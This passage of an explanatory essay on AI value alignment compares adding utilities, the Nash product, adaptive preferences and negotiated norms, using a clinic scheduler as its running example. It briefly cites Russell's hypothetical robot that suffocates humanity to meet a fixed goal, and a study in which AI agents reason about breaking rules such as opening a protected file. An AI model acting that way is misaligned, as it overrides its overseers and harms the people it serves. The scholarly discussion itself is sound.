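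She could prefer 51 minutes for everybody without using logarithms, because plan B already had the larger total under the risk-averse patient's utilities. The choices are consistent with many scales and many degrees of aversion to inequality, and the Nash product is only one possibility.

The participants could have been adding utilities that rise more slowly as the benefit grows. People value a first $50 more than a second, and years of life may work similarly. But logarithmic utility implies a great deal of caution. A patient whose utility was the logarithm of the minutes saved would accept 22 minutes for certain rather than a one-third chance of 1 minute and a two-thirds chance of 101. Many people would surely take the gamble when only minutes were at stake. If they also refused to impose the same spread on three separate groups, that would be evidence that they care about fairness between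 people as well as the declining value of minutes. An experiment could test this by asking each participant about both the gamble and the groups. Moore and colleagues asked only about groups, and analysed the four kinds of benefit together, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

The word "compromise" is another difficulty. To many people, it means an outcome in which everybody gives something up, so a proposal that leaves one group with a single minute hardly qualifies, even if it does the most good. The language models were also told that several parties might have to accept slightly less to "best balance the desires of the group". Asking which proposal the department should adopt, or which would do the most good, might have produced different answers. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what people regard as a compromise, but weaker evidence of how they think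 a health department should decide.

### Whether an AI system should follow popular intuition

If better experiments confirmed that most people reject adding up the numbers even when those numbers are utilities, that would be evidence against addition as a description of how people make decisions for groups. It would not settle whether an AI system should stop adding utilities.

One reason to use a different rule is that people have to live with the system's decisions. Patients may refuse to use a scheduler they consider unfair, and a public clinic arguably owes them a rule they can accept. Moore and colleagues call the Nash product "contractualist" because it comes from a theory of agreement, but the participants in their experiments didn't bargain or agree to anything. They judged proposals for strangers, and nobody consulted the people in the neglected group.

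A utilitarian can reply that intuitions about numbers are often unreliable. Many people's choices in Allais's problem violate expected utility, and few would conclude that a machine should copy them. Harsanyi could add that intuition also favours giving the antibiotic to the patient who would recover. He and the critics of the sum would then both be relying on intuitions about particular cases, so neither can dismiss the other's. The experiments at least show that discomfort with plan A extends beyond a few philosophers.

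Following popular opinion would also require a rule for combining opinions. Among participants who saw no charts, 54% chose the proposal selected by multiplying utilities and 17% chose the one selected by adding them. A developer who adopts multiplication because of those figures is letting a majority decide how to treat minorities. Anyone who thinks a majority should not have the final say on plan A needs a reason to let one choose the formula.

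The participants also never faced the scenario that best supports addition, in which the clinic draws lots for group 1's place under plan A and every patient prefers the draw to plan B. Moore and colleagues told participants exactly which group would get the single minute. People who reject plan A when they know who will get the minute might accept it after a fair draw, so a scheduler using a rule inferred from their answers could refuse a draw that all its patients wanted.

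## The case for reading preferences in light of how they arose

Adding, multiplying and voting all start from a list of what people prefer, and some critics think the trouble starts with that list, before anyone has picked a formula. Suppose the clinic's form asks whether patients mind waiting, and four forms come back marked "no". One patient enjoys an hour alone with a book. Another never touched the question, because the form came with "no" already ticked. The third minds a lot but thinks it rude to complain to overworked nurses. The fourth has waited for hours in public offices all her life and no longer expects anything else. The scheduler records the same answer for all four and gives them the same low utility for time saved.

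### The argument in steps

The critics' reasoning has four premises:

- Reasons, social norms and outside conditions together produce each preference that a system records.
- Different combinations of them can produce the same record.
- Which combination produced a record bears on what the person values, and therefore on what a system should do for her.
- AI developers usually keep the record and discard the rest.

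If all four are true, a system that adds up the records lacks something it needs to know.

The claims about how records arise and what developers keep are empirical. The Pell Grant example, with its hidden context, showed how much annotators' labels can omit. The claim that one record can have several causes also has a logical basis. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a person who pursues her preferences from one who works against them, even if we favour simpler explanations. Anyone who learns preferences from behaviour therefore assumes something about what caused it, and the critics want that assumption checked.

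The claim that a system should consider what caused people's preferences is partly moral. Whether the patient with the ready-ticked box would untick it if asked is a factual question, but deciding whether the clinic should do more for the fourth patient than her own answer calls for requires a moral judgment. She may sincerely not mind waiting, and a utilitarian who cares only about satisfying people's actual preferences could accept every fact about her history and still deny that it matters.

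The argument also depends on the causes varying systematically. If thousands of patients misreported their feelings at random, the errors would mostly cancel in the total. But people who have spent their lives in queues are likely to belong to the same group, so their answers would shift the total in one direction.

David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, made an early form of this complaint in his 2019 review of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* for *Nature*. Russell imagines a geoengineering robot that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic. Leslie struggled to find any intelligence in such a machine. People want less acidic oceans because they care about the life that depends on them, so a machine that killed everyone to provide them would have misunderstood the request. Russell would agree, since he tells such stories to warn against machines with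 fixed objectives. He proposes machines that stay uncertain about what people prefer and learn it from their behaviour, which he calls the ultimate source of information. Later critics reply that behaviour, like a request, needs interpreting.

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, gives an example from hospitals. Nurses may learn to focus on holistic care and on speaking up for patients, and physicians on accurate diagnosis and treatment. A developer who pools their judgements of an AI system's advice may not notice that the two professions used different standards. More annotators from each profession would make the average more precise, but the average still wouldn't describe good nursing or good medicine.

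### A box that was already ticked

Economists met the same problem when they tried to evaluate policies for people whose choices depend on how the options are presented. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe every choice situation as a pair $(X, d)$, where *X* is the menu of options and *d* is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect what the person chooses but that a planner does not consider relevant to how good the options are. Examples include a prominent default, the time of the choice, and an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. Hunger is not ancillary, because it changes what a meal is worth to the person.

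Write $C(X,d)$ for whatever she is willing to choose in that situation. Bernheim and Rangel's ranking is then

$$x\,P^*\,y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ in which both are available.}$$

In words, *x* ranks above *y* only if she never chooses *y* when she could have had *x*.

Suppose the clinic's booking form lists some appointment times and preselects one of them. A patient responds as follows.

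| Times on the form | Preselected time | Time she books |
|---|---|---|
| Morning, afternoon, evening | Morning | Morning |
| Morning, afternoon, evening | Afternoon | Afternoon |
| Morning, afternoon, evening | Evening | Morning |
| Morning, afternoon | Morning | Morning |
| Morning, afternoon | Afternoon | Afternoon |
| Morning, evening | Either | Morning |
| Afternoon, evening | Either | Afternoon |

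She never books an evening when she could have a morning or an afternoon, so mornings and afternoons both rank above evenings. They are not ranked against each other, because she has chosen each when the other was available.

Suppose a clinic sends a patient forms that list only morning and afternoon appointments, and she always keeps the preselected option. If the clinic preselected morning on 90% of the forms, she would book mornings 90% of the time, and a reward model fitted to her bookings would assign morning a higher reward than afternoon by ln 9, or about 2.2. If the clinic preselected afternoon on 90% of the forms instead, the same patient would appear to prefer afternoons by 2.2.

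The ranking $P^*$ leaves some comparisons unsettled, but it can never contain a cycle. If it ranked morning above afternoon, afternoon above evening and evening above morning, a patient offered all three on one form could not book any of them, because she never books a time when one ranked above it is available. In any situation that counts, $P^*$ also never ranks another time on the form above the one she books. Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other ranking with this property settles fewer comparisons.

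They don't try to find out why she chose as she did. They hold that choices should guide policy in their own right, without guesses about the objectives behind them. This gives the critics only part of what they want, because the method detects that her preference for mornings depends on the form but doesn't show whether she cares about mornings.

An analyst can get further by excluding choices a person made while misunderstanding her options. Bernheim and Rangel mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although traffic comes from the right. We don't infer that they wanted to be hit by a car. In the clinic, suppose that whenever the form preselected afternoon, the morning times were below the bottom of the screen and the patient never scrolled down. If we exclude those forms, she always chose morning over afternoon, so morning now ranks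 first.

It may be better to give hurried choices less weight than to exclude them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling people as making sensible use of limited time and attention. A system that did this would still learn from a hurried choice, but would treat it as weaker evidence of what someone wants than a choice she had thought about for longer.

### Clicks and considered wishes

People sometimes choose things they don't want, even when they fully understand their options. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, when she hopes he will take it away. If she had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been kind.

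Their model applies this to someone scrolling through a feed. Each item is worth *v* to her on average, judged by her considered wishes, and the time it takes would have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each item there is a probability *q* that she still has an interest in more. There is also a probability *p* that an item hooks her, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to. Her interest lasts for $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each gives her a net benefit of $v-W$. After that she gets nothing from the feed but keeps scrolling for another $p/(1-p)$ items, each of which costs her *W*. Hence

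$$\text{net value} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

She stays away altogether if the net value would be negative. With *v* = 3 and *W* = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More compulsive | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Still more compulsive | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
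| Too compulsive | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| More interesting | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Two of these feeds keep her for four items, but one is worth four times as much to her as the other. A platform that measures only visit length cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed more compulsive, her visits will triple in length and then stop when she deletes her account.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the mistake comes from treating behaviour as preference. A browser plug-in the user installed for her own benefit would make the same mistake if it learned only from what held her attention. Removing everything compulsive isn't the answer either, because gripping items may also be more worthwhile. If the value of an item rose with its pull, as 3 + 2*p*, the best feed for this user would have a *p* of 0.5 and be worth 5 to her, compared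 with 4 for a feed with no pull.

The model implies several ways for a platform to find out which kind of feed it has. The platform could ask users after a visit whether they were glad of the time they spent. It could check whether people come back less often as their visits get longer. Or it could insert a break, which would give users who are merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who are still interested would carry on afterwards. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues would use them mainly to decide how far to trust the clicks.

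### The last apple

Preferences can also depend on what other people expect. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) describes a dinner guest who can take the last apple from the fruit basket or take nothing. She would like the apple, but she takes nothing because it would be rude to leave none for anyone else. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

She never takes the last apple but always takes one when there are two, and no fixed utilities for "apple" and "nothing" can produce both choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, extended to menus of more than two options, her manners count as inconsistency. Fitted to equal numbers of dinners with one apple and with two, the formula would predict that she takes the last apple 41% of the time and one of two apples 59% of the time. The ranking $P^*$ does no better, since it leaves apple and nothing unranked, as though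 her wishes were unclear, when anyone who has been to a dinner party would understand them.

Sen concluded that nobody can judge whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show how to include a norm in the formal theory. They add a list *N* of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from it. A person is then rational if she picks the best of the options that remain. For the guest,

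$$N = \{(\{\text{nothing, apple}\},\ \text{apple})\},$$

and with that one entry, a simple preference for an apple over nothing explains both dinners.

An analyst who could put anything into *N* could explain any behaviour by listing every option the person didn't choose as forbidden. Evidence for the norm therefore has to come from something other than the choices themselves, such as what guests say about table manners or how they look at the person who takes the last apple.

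In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites a woman to tea. She would accept, but when he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she goes home. Here too an extra option changes the choice between the original two, but the reason is what she learns about her host rather than etiquette. An AI assistant that recorded only menus and choices would treat her and the dinner guest alike, although they need different help. It should buy more apples for the dinner guest and stop suggesting that the other woman have tea with this acquaintance, even if he never mentions cocaine again.

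Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences may depend on the process of choosing, including who does it. This makes it harder for an assistant to choose on someone's behalf. A guest who won't reach for the last apple might be delighted if her host put it on her plate. A robot waiter should serve it to her if she refrained only to avoid looking greedy, but not if she wanted somebody else to have it. Both motives produce the same behaviour whenever she chooses for herself, so the robot would have to ask her or know something about her manners.

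### Sour grapes

The patient who has waited in queues all her life answered truthfully, without misreading the form, acting on impulse or holding back out of politeness. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed preferences like hers in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this kind of change from deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. The fox never decides to change his tastes, and would not recognise this account of how they changed. If all that matters is satisfying preferences, keeping the grapes out of reach does the fox no harm.

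Amartya Sen found such adaptation among some of the world's poorest people. He often cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, while hardly any of the widows did. He took the widows' answers as evidence that they had learned to expect little. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and did not consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to discuss the matter. Sen and Nussbaum both concluded that a government should consider what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can be well nourished, as well as how satisfied they say they are.

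How the scheduler treats such answers can matter as much as the choice of formula. If the clinic counts each minute for group 1 as half a unit because its members say they don't mind waiting, plan A beats plan C by 202.5 to 172.5. If it decides that long experience of queues has made them understate their interest, and counts each of their minutes as 1.2 units, plan C wins by 204 to 203.2, even though the clinic adds up the numbers in both cases.

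But the clinic needs a justification for replacing 0.5 with 1.2. A patient in group 1 could fairly complain that it has ignored her own account of her life because she is poor. Rich patients have also adapted, to private rooms and prompt appointments, yet nobody proposes to give less weight to their irritation when a doctor is ten minutes late.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner takes this side in "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009). People adapt to their limits all the time, and are often wise to do so. Someone who is not good enough to become a concert pianist may come to love teaching the piano, and it would be strange to say that her love of teaching counts for less because she once failed an audition. For Bruckner, a preference gives a person a reason to act, however it arose, if she would endorse it on reflection. A clinic that followed him would tell the fourth patient that shorter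 waits were possible, ask her to think about it, and accept her answer if she still didn't mind waiting.

Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), keeps the idea that some adaptive preferences call for a response, but limits it to those that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, and that the person formed under bad conditions and would probably give up under better ones. Khader also rejects the assumption that people with such preferences can't think for themselves. A woman who eats less so that her husband can eat more may be making the best bargain open to her. Outsiders who suspect an adaptive preference should therefore talk to the person and try to improve her options rather than simply overrule her. By Khader's standard, an extra half-hour in a waiting room hardly threatens anyone's flourishing, but a queue so long that a patient stops collecting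 her insulin would.

Bruckner and Khader disagree about someone who reflects carefully and still endorses a serious deprivation. Bruckner would count her preference like any other, while Khader would still see a reason to improve her conditions and find out whether she changed her mind. Khader's advice doesn't require anyone to calculate what the person would have wanted in a different life, but it is less useful to a scheduler that has to adopt one of three plans by Monday. The scheduler must assign some number to group 1's minutes, and accepting the patients' answers unchanged is as much a judgement about those answers as correcting them.

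### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

The methods described so far begin with a choice and add information about the situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues begin with the person's reasons. They argue that people construct preferences out of values such as honesty, beauty and health, so a system that knows only the finished preference will struggle to predict what someone would want when an unfamiliar option appears. They propose modelling a decision in three stages:

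- *Evaluate.* The person judges the options by each relevant value separately.
- *Commensurate.* She weighs those judgements against one another, in a way that depends on the context, and arrives at a ranking that may have gaps.
- *Decide.* She acts on the ranking.

A patient in group 2 may find that plan A saves her more time but plan B seems fairer. Choosing for herself, she may give most weight to her own time and pick A, while on the clinic's advisory panel she may put fairness first and pick B. A single utility function for the two plans would make her look inconsistent, but under the three-stage model both choices follow from the same pair of judgements. The model also allows for cases where a person cannot weigh one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers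 material security but no political freedom.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that giving a reward model time and fairness as two of its inputs would not be enough, because many values involve too much reasoning to serve as simple inputs. For instance, to judge whether an action is helpful, you have to work out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brings it closer. They also note that a utility function with several inputs still assumes that people can always trade one value off against another.

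Philosophers call concepts like "helpful" and "cruel" thick because they describe a thing as well as judge it, unlike thin concepts such as "good" and "bad". Li recommends attaching thick concepts to preferences. When an annotator calls a reply unkind instead of just marking it as worse, the developer learns what is wrong with it and which other replies probably have the same fault.

The three-stage model is still a proposal, and it makes learning harder in one respect. A system that observes only the final choice must infer the person's values, how she weighs them, and how she turns a ranking into action. Even a single utility function was difficult to recover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may contain too little information. They suggest using large language models, which have learned a good deal about how people use evaluative words, as one part of a more structured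 model of human thought.

### What a system would record and do

A clinic that took all this seriously would keep more than the word "no". For the four patients, it might proceed like this:

| Why the patient answered "no" | What the clinic would also record | What the scheduler would do |
|---|---|---|
| She likes to read there | The reason she gave | Count the answer as it stands |
| The box was already ticked | The preselected answer, and how long she spent on the page | Ask again with both boxes empty |
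| She didn't want to seem rude | That a nurse handed her the form and collected it | Ask again anonymously |
| She has always had to wait | Her past waiting times, and whether she knew of any alternative | Offer her a prompt appointment, then ask again |

Three of the four responses involve asking again, and none requires the scheduler to invent a utility on a patient's behalf. If the clinic has to choose a plan before the new answers arrive, it can calculate the result under several readings of the old ones. A plan that is best under all of them is a safe choice. If the readings rank the plans differently, as they do with plans A and C, a member of staff should know that the decision depends on how to interpret group 1's answers.

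A chatbot developer could make similar changes. The training data could include the instructions annotators received, the replies they compared, the time they took and the reasons they gave. The developer could keep judgements of helpfulness and harm separate, and let the chatbot ask the user a question when the two conflict.

Developers may be moving the other way. Smart and colleagues observe that researchers are replacing human annotators with synthetic data and language models as judges, and they worry that this will close off other ways of contesting the values built into a system. When a language model produces a label, nobody can go back to an annotator to ask about it.

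Recording circumstances also has drawbacks. Written reasons take longer to collect than clicks. Some patients would rather put up with a poor schedule than let the clinic keep notes on how long they hesitated or how often other public services have kept them waiting. A prompt appointment might change the fourth patient's preference as well as reveal it, which raises the separate problem of systems that influence the people they learn from.

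### Who decides which circumstances count

An analyst has to decide which conditions of a choice count as part of the option. If every detail counted, "morning, preselected, on a rainy Tuesday" would be a different option from "morning" on any other form. No two choices would ever involve the same options, and past choices would give no guidance about future ones. Bernheim and Rangel propose treating a condition as ancillary if it concerns the act of choosing, and so changes when somebody else takes over the decision. The colour of a car is not ancillary, because it means the same whoever chooses, so a planner who has to give someone a red car or a green one can ask which she would choose. They admit that other analysts may draw the line elsewhere.

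Which choices an analyst treats as relevant to welfare can completely change the recommendation. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, studied American pension schemes that enrol employees at a default contribution rate. They found that virtually any default could be optimal, depending on that judgement and on the theory of behaviour. They considered only two defaults reasonably robust, zero and the highest rate that the employer matches. Part of the difficulty is that people keep a default for different reasons. A rule that forces employees to choose for themselves harms someone who finds the paperwork a real burden, but someone who never noticed that she had a choice might be glad of it.

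Asking the person does not always settle which of her choices to trust. Suppose she plans on Monday to skip dessert on Friday, and on Friday she orders it. Some would trust Monday's choice because temptation was not distorting it, while others would trust Friday's because only then could she appreciate what she would be missing. Kleinberg and colleagues openly side with the considered self. We could ask her which choice she stands by, but Bernheim and Rangel point out that her answer could decide between the two only if she gave it on Monday or earlier. It would then be another choice made days before the dessert.

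A developer who declines to interpret clicks and counts them all equally has still decided that impulse, defaults and deprivation make no difference, usually without giving a reason. Bernheim and Rangel at least require analysts to list the choices they exclude, so that anyone who disagrees can put them back and see whether the conclusion changes. Their preferred ground for exclusion, evidence that the person misunderstood her options, is fairly narrow and would rarely give a company an excuse to overrule people whose tastes it disliked.

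Such a narrow rule works well for pre-ticked boxes, but it doesn't cover the fourth patient, who may understand her options as well as anyone. To treat her answer differently, the clinic needs a view about what people are entitled to expect from a health service, and it cannot get that from its records of patients' preferences. It also matters who holds the view, because a company that earns money from long visits has a motive to classify compulsive scrolling as a considered choice, and a clinic that is short of doctors has a motive to believe patients who say they don't mind waiting.

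## The case for norms people could agree on

The clinic could work out a standard with its patients and staff for what patients are entitled to expect. They might agree that no group should have to wait more than an hour so that others can save time. If group 1 waits longer than that under plan A, the plan breaks the rule, whatever its total and whatever group 1 wrote on the form. The clinic would still collect preferences, but only as evidence of which standards people can live with, and the scheduler's target would be the agreed standard.

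### A standard for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose this approach for AI systems in general. It has four steps:

- Developers identify the system's role, such as driving a car or assisting one person.
- The people affected negotiate the standards that systems in that role should meet.
- Developers train the system to meet those standards, using human judgements as evidence of what the standards require.
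- Other systems follow other standards, and each can serve its own users as long as it doesn't harm outsiders.

A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant doesn't presume to know what its user wants, may put her values before an immediate request, and may refuse to harm others on her behalf. If she cannot rank two very different options, it helps her understand both and leaves the choice to her, whereas a system built to maximise her utility would have to pick one.

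Chatbot developers may already be doing something like this without describing it that way. They usually ask annotators questions such as how well a reply follows the instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues interpret the answers as judgements of whether the reply is good of its kind. A judge at a dog show can rank a poodle above a terrier without wanting to own either. If annotators judge replies in this way, the model learns a standard of helpfulness or harmlessness from their choices.

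Treating labels as judgements rather than preferences changes how a developer should handle disagreement, but ordinary RLHF does not distinguish between the two. Suppose sixty annotators call a medical reply accurate and forty call it wrong. A developer who treats the labels as preferences has two groups to satisfy, while one who treats them as judgements should find out who is right. If the forty are pharmacists, she should probably believe them.

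Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would sometimes give some people more say than others. In their example of copyrighted stories, they consider a veto for copyright holders, even if most users would enjoy the stories. To judge harm, they suggest choosing annotators from the people most exposed to it, who also tend to know more about its effects.

### One system for everybody

Advocates of agreed norms want to avoid a single powerful AI that infers the preferences of all humanity, combines them and maximises the result. One of their arguments against it is that nobody has a neutral scale for comparing gains between people, so any scale needs a moral justification that utility theory can't supply.

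Another objection is that the computation is intractable. The system would have to infer billions of people's preferences from limited information and coordinate global production to satisfy them. Austrian economists argued similarly against central planning, and computer scientists have since proved that optimal planning under uncertainty is sometimes undecidable and otherwise extremely hard. Markets and other decentralised arrangements sometimes need exponentially less computation.

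The third argument is political. Any company that could build such a system needs investors and must obey its own country's laws, so it has little incentive to serve everyone impartially. Trying to build one would also concentrate enormous power, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect that the system would end up imposing its creators' values.

A utilitarian can accept the computational and political arguments, since she might expect many modest systems with negotiated rules to produce more welfare than a failed attempt at a global planner. Neither argument applies to a clinic scheduler that adds up three numbers. The computational argument also gives little reason to prefer ideal agreement as a standard, because working out what billions of people would ideally agree to is hardly easier than maximising their utility. Only the argument about comparability challenges the sum as a standard of what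 an AI system ought to do.

### Where the norms come from

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that people will keep disagreeing about morality, so developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could regard as fair. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) explains that he suggested asking people to choose principles without knowing their own position, as Rawls had proposed for choosing the principles of a society.

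That paper reports five experiments in which 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. One principle gave priority to the worst-off, and the other aimed at the largest total. Participants who didn't know their own position in the group were more likely to give priority to the worst-off than those who did, and their attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference. Harsanyi thought that rational people who didn't know their position would maximise the average, so the result counts against his view as a description of what people do. But because participants had only two principles to choose from, the experiments don't show how much of the total people would give up to help the worst-off.

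Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, focus on the process that produces the principles. They argue that two common targets for AI systems, following human intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless, give too little guidance when several parties are involved and don't adequately address the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people affected. They want principles that result from a fair process, that people with different beliefs can accept as justified, and that vary with context. By that standard, plan A's larger total would not be enough to justify it to group 1.

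A fair process must also deal with claims of different strengths. AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* builds on the work of Gabriel and the philosopher John Broome, and argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. One way to do so is a lottery that gives people with stronger claims better odds.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that societies depend on shared values at all. They argue that people who disagree deeply can still live together because they have laws, courts, manners and other ways to settle conflicts. In their theory, a behaviour is a norm if people conventionally approve of it or disapprove of its opposite. Many norms are unwritten, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Norms also depend on the setting.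 For example, an assistant for comedy writers can swear, but one for kindergarten teachers shouldn't. Leibo and colleagues would therefore like communities to customise many different AI systems. Where people must share a system, any decision about it will leave some worse off, and Leibo and colleagues think it is important to keep those people engaged in society.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, take as their ideal whatever the affected people would agree to if they could bargain with perfect information and unlimited time. Since no system can work that out for every decision, it should approximate the bargain as cheaply as the stakes allow. It could follow a rule in ordinary cases, simulate a negotiation in unusual ones, and bring in real people when a new situation is important enough. One way to formalise this is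 to have the system choose the method *m* that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)\right],$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement the method leads to, $\Delta u_i$ is person *i*'s gain compared with not cooperating, and *C* is the cost of computing, storing rules and consulting people. The first term is the Nash product.

For example, a town might ban noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours might agree to a late party on New Year's Eve. Levine and colleagues treat the ban as a convenient substitute for an agreement among neighbours, so a system that knew of their consent could allow an exception. Leibo and colleagues hold that what is appropriate depends on what the community approves of. The two theories could therefore lead to different decisions if the town disapproved of late music even when everyone in earshot had consented.

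Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 cases in which an AI agent could break a rule, such as by opening a protected file whose owner it could not reach. In half the cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. The models often got these cases wrong when prompted to reason from rules. They got nearly all of them right when prompted to simulate a negotiation, but their answers were much longer. When prompted to choose a method first, they were fairly accurate with shorter answers. However, the researchers used their own theory to write both the cases and the correct answers, so the experiment shows that models can apply the theory, but not that the people affected would accept the results.

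### Written principles in practice

Leading developers already train chatbots on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own replies according to a list of principles, and learns from the revisions. A model then judges new replies by the principles, and its judgements train a reward model, much as annotators' choices do in RLHF. *Constitutional AI Alignment* quotes an early principle for choosing the reply that was "as harmless and ethical as possible". The original version drew one of sixteen principles at random for each comparison, so the reward model learned a blend of them. This procedure combines different principles into one score, though it doesn't add up people's preferences.

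Anthropic's current constitution for its chatbot Claude, by Amanda Askell and colleagues (2026), explains the company's reasons as well as its instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules first, then the instructions of the business using the model, then the user's. Both documents resemble the role-specific standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, except that the companies wrote them and the people affected did not negotiate them.

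Principles also leave many decisions open. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in a substantial share of preference data, the principles conflict or favour neither reply. An annotator choosing between a frank and a reassuring reply to a worried patient has to decide which principle matters more. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges, and argues that current methods give them too much discretion with too little scrutiny. If the developer then pools the annotators' choices, how the principles apply depends on how many labels each reply received.

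In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model and vote on them. They grouped people who tended to vote alike, then multiplied the groups' rates of agreement instead of adding up votes. This favoured principles with support across groups. Suppose 95% of a group of 900 accept one principle but only 20% of a group of 100 do, while 70% of each group accept another. The first gets more votes, 875 to 700, but the second has the higher product, 0.49 against 0.19. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on principles Anthropic had written. The public's model showed less social bias on a standard test, and the two did about equally well on language and mathematics.

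OpenAI also funded public-input projects. According to *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, most of the teams produced general principles, and it isn't obvious when a system has upheld such a principle or what it should do when two conflict. In 2025 OpenAI asked over a thousand people to rank specific replies, compared their rankings with the Model Spec, and changed parts of the document in response, though the company decided which changes to make.

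Some standards of agreement are numerical. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes that an answer on a controversial topic should win as much approval as possible from each side, with equal percentages approving. If the sides are the same size, an answer that 55% of each side consider fair would beat one that 80% of one side and 40% of the other consider fair, although the second has more approval overall.

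In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) tried to learn principles from the reasons people gave for preferring one reply to another. In one of their examples, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two replies ask what this means. The annotator preferred the longer reply because, she explained, the shorter one seemed dismissive. Her choice alone might have suggested that she valued detail. A language model turned such reasons into general principles, and the researchers kept the five that best predicted annotators' choices. They added five more from a survey about how people wanted AI to behave.

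Of 51 participants who compared these ten principles with ten inferred from choices alone, 41 preferred the new list for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Annotators' reasons may not explain this preference, because only the new list also included principles from the survey, where safety and fairness came up much more often than in those reasons. All 70 comments that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new list. Another 50 participants, who rated the principles one at a time, had no clear preference for either set.

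Scoring the principles also involves counting. A principle's score is the number of choices it predicts correctly, divided by nine more than the number it is relevant to. A principle that correctly predicts all six choices it is relevant to scores 0.4, while one that correctly predicts 180 of 291 scores 0.6. This puts concerns that rarely come up at a disadvantage. Bell and colleagues warn that the scores don't amount to public support, and say that stakeholders should discuss and ratify the principles before a developer uses them.

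### When people do not agree

People may not be able to agree on norms. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI do not give an AI system's controversial outputs adequate justification or political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree about morality.

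Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people who disagree can use separate systems when those systems hardly affect anyone else. Even rivals have reason to agree on minimum safety standards. Agreeing on some rules should also be easier than agreeing on how to weigh everybody's preferences, which a utilitarian system would require.

Relying on norms people could agree on works well for writing assistants but less well for a clinic with a single appointment book. The patients may quickly agree that the schedule should be fair, then argue over whether plan A or plan C is fairer. If the clinic waits for unanimity, it keeps its existing schedule, which suits the patients who already benefit from it.

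### Whether agreement conceals a sum

When people haven't reached an agreement, Zhi-Xuan et al. and Levine et al. would let a system follow norms that people would agree to. Someone then has to specify what these imaginary parties know, what happens if they fail to agree, and how they settle their differences. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who is also imaginary, maximises average utility.

Levine and colleagues also allow a system to add up utilities when simulating a negotiation would take too much effort. The system could then maximise expected welfare using weights agreed beforehand, and they suggest equal weights as a reasonable default. Their formula also needs a common unit, which the Nash product alone does not. Doubling one person's utilities doubles the product but not the cost *C*, so the system might put more effort into the same decision. To prevent this, the designer has to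 fix everyone's scale, as a utilitarian does.

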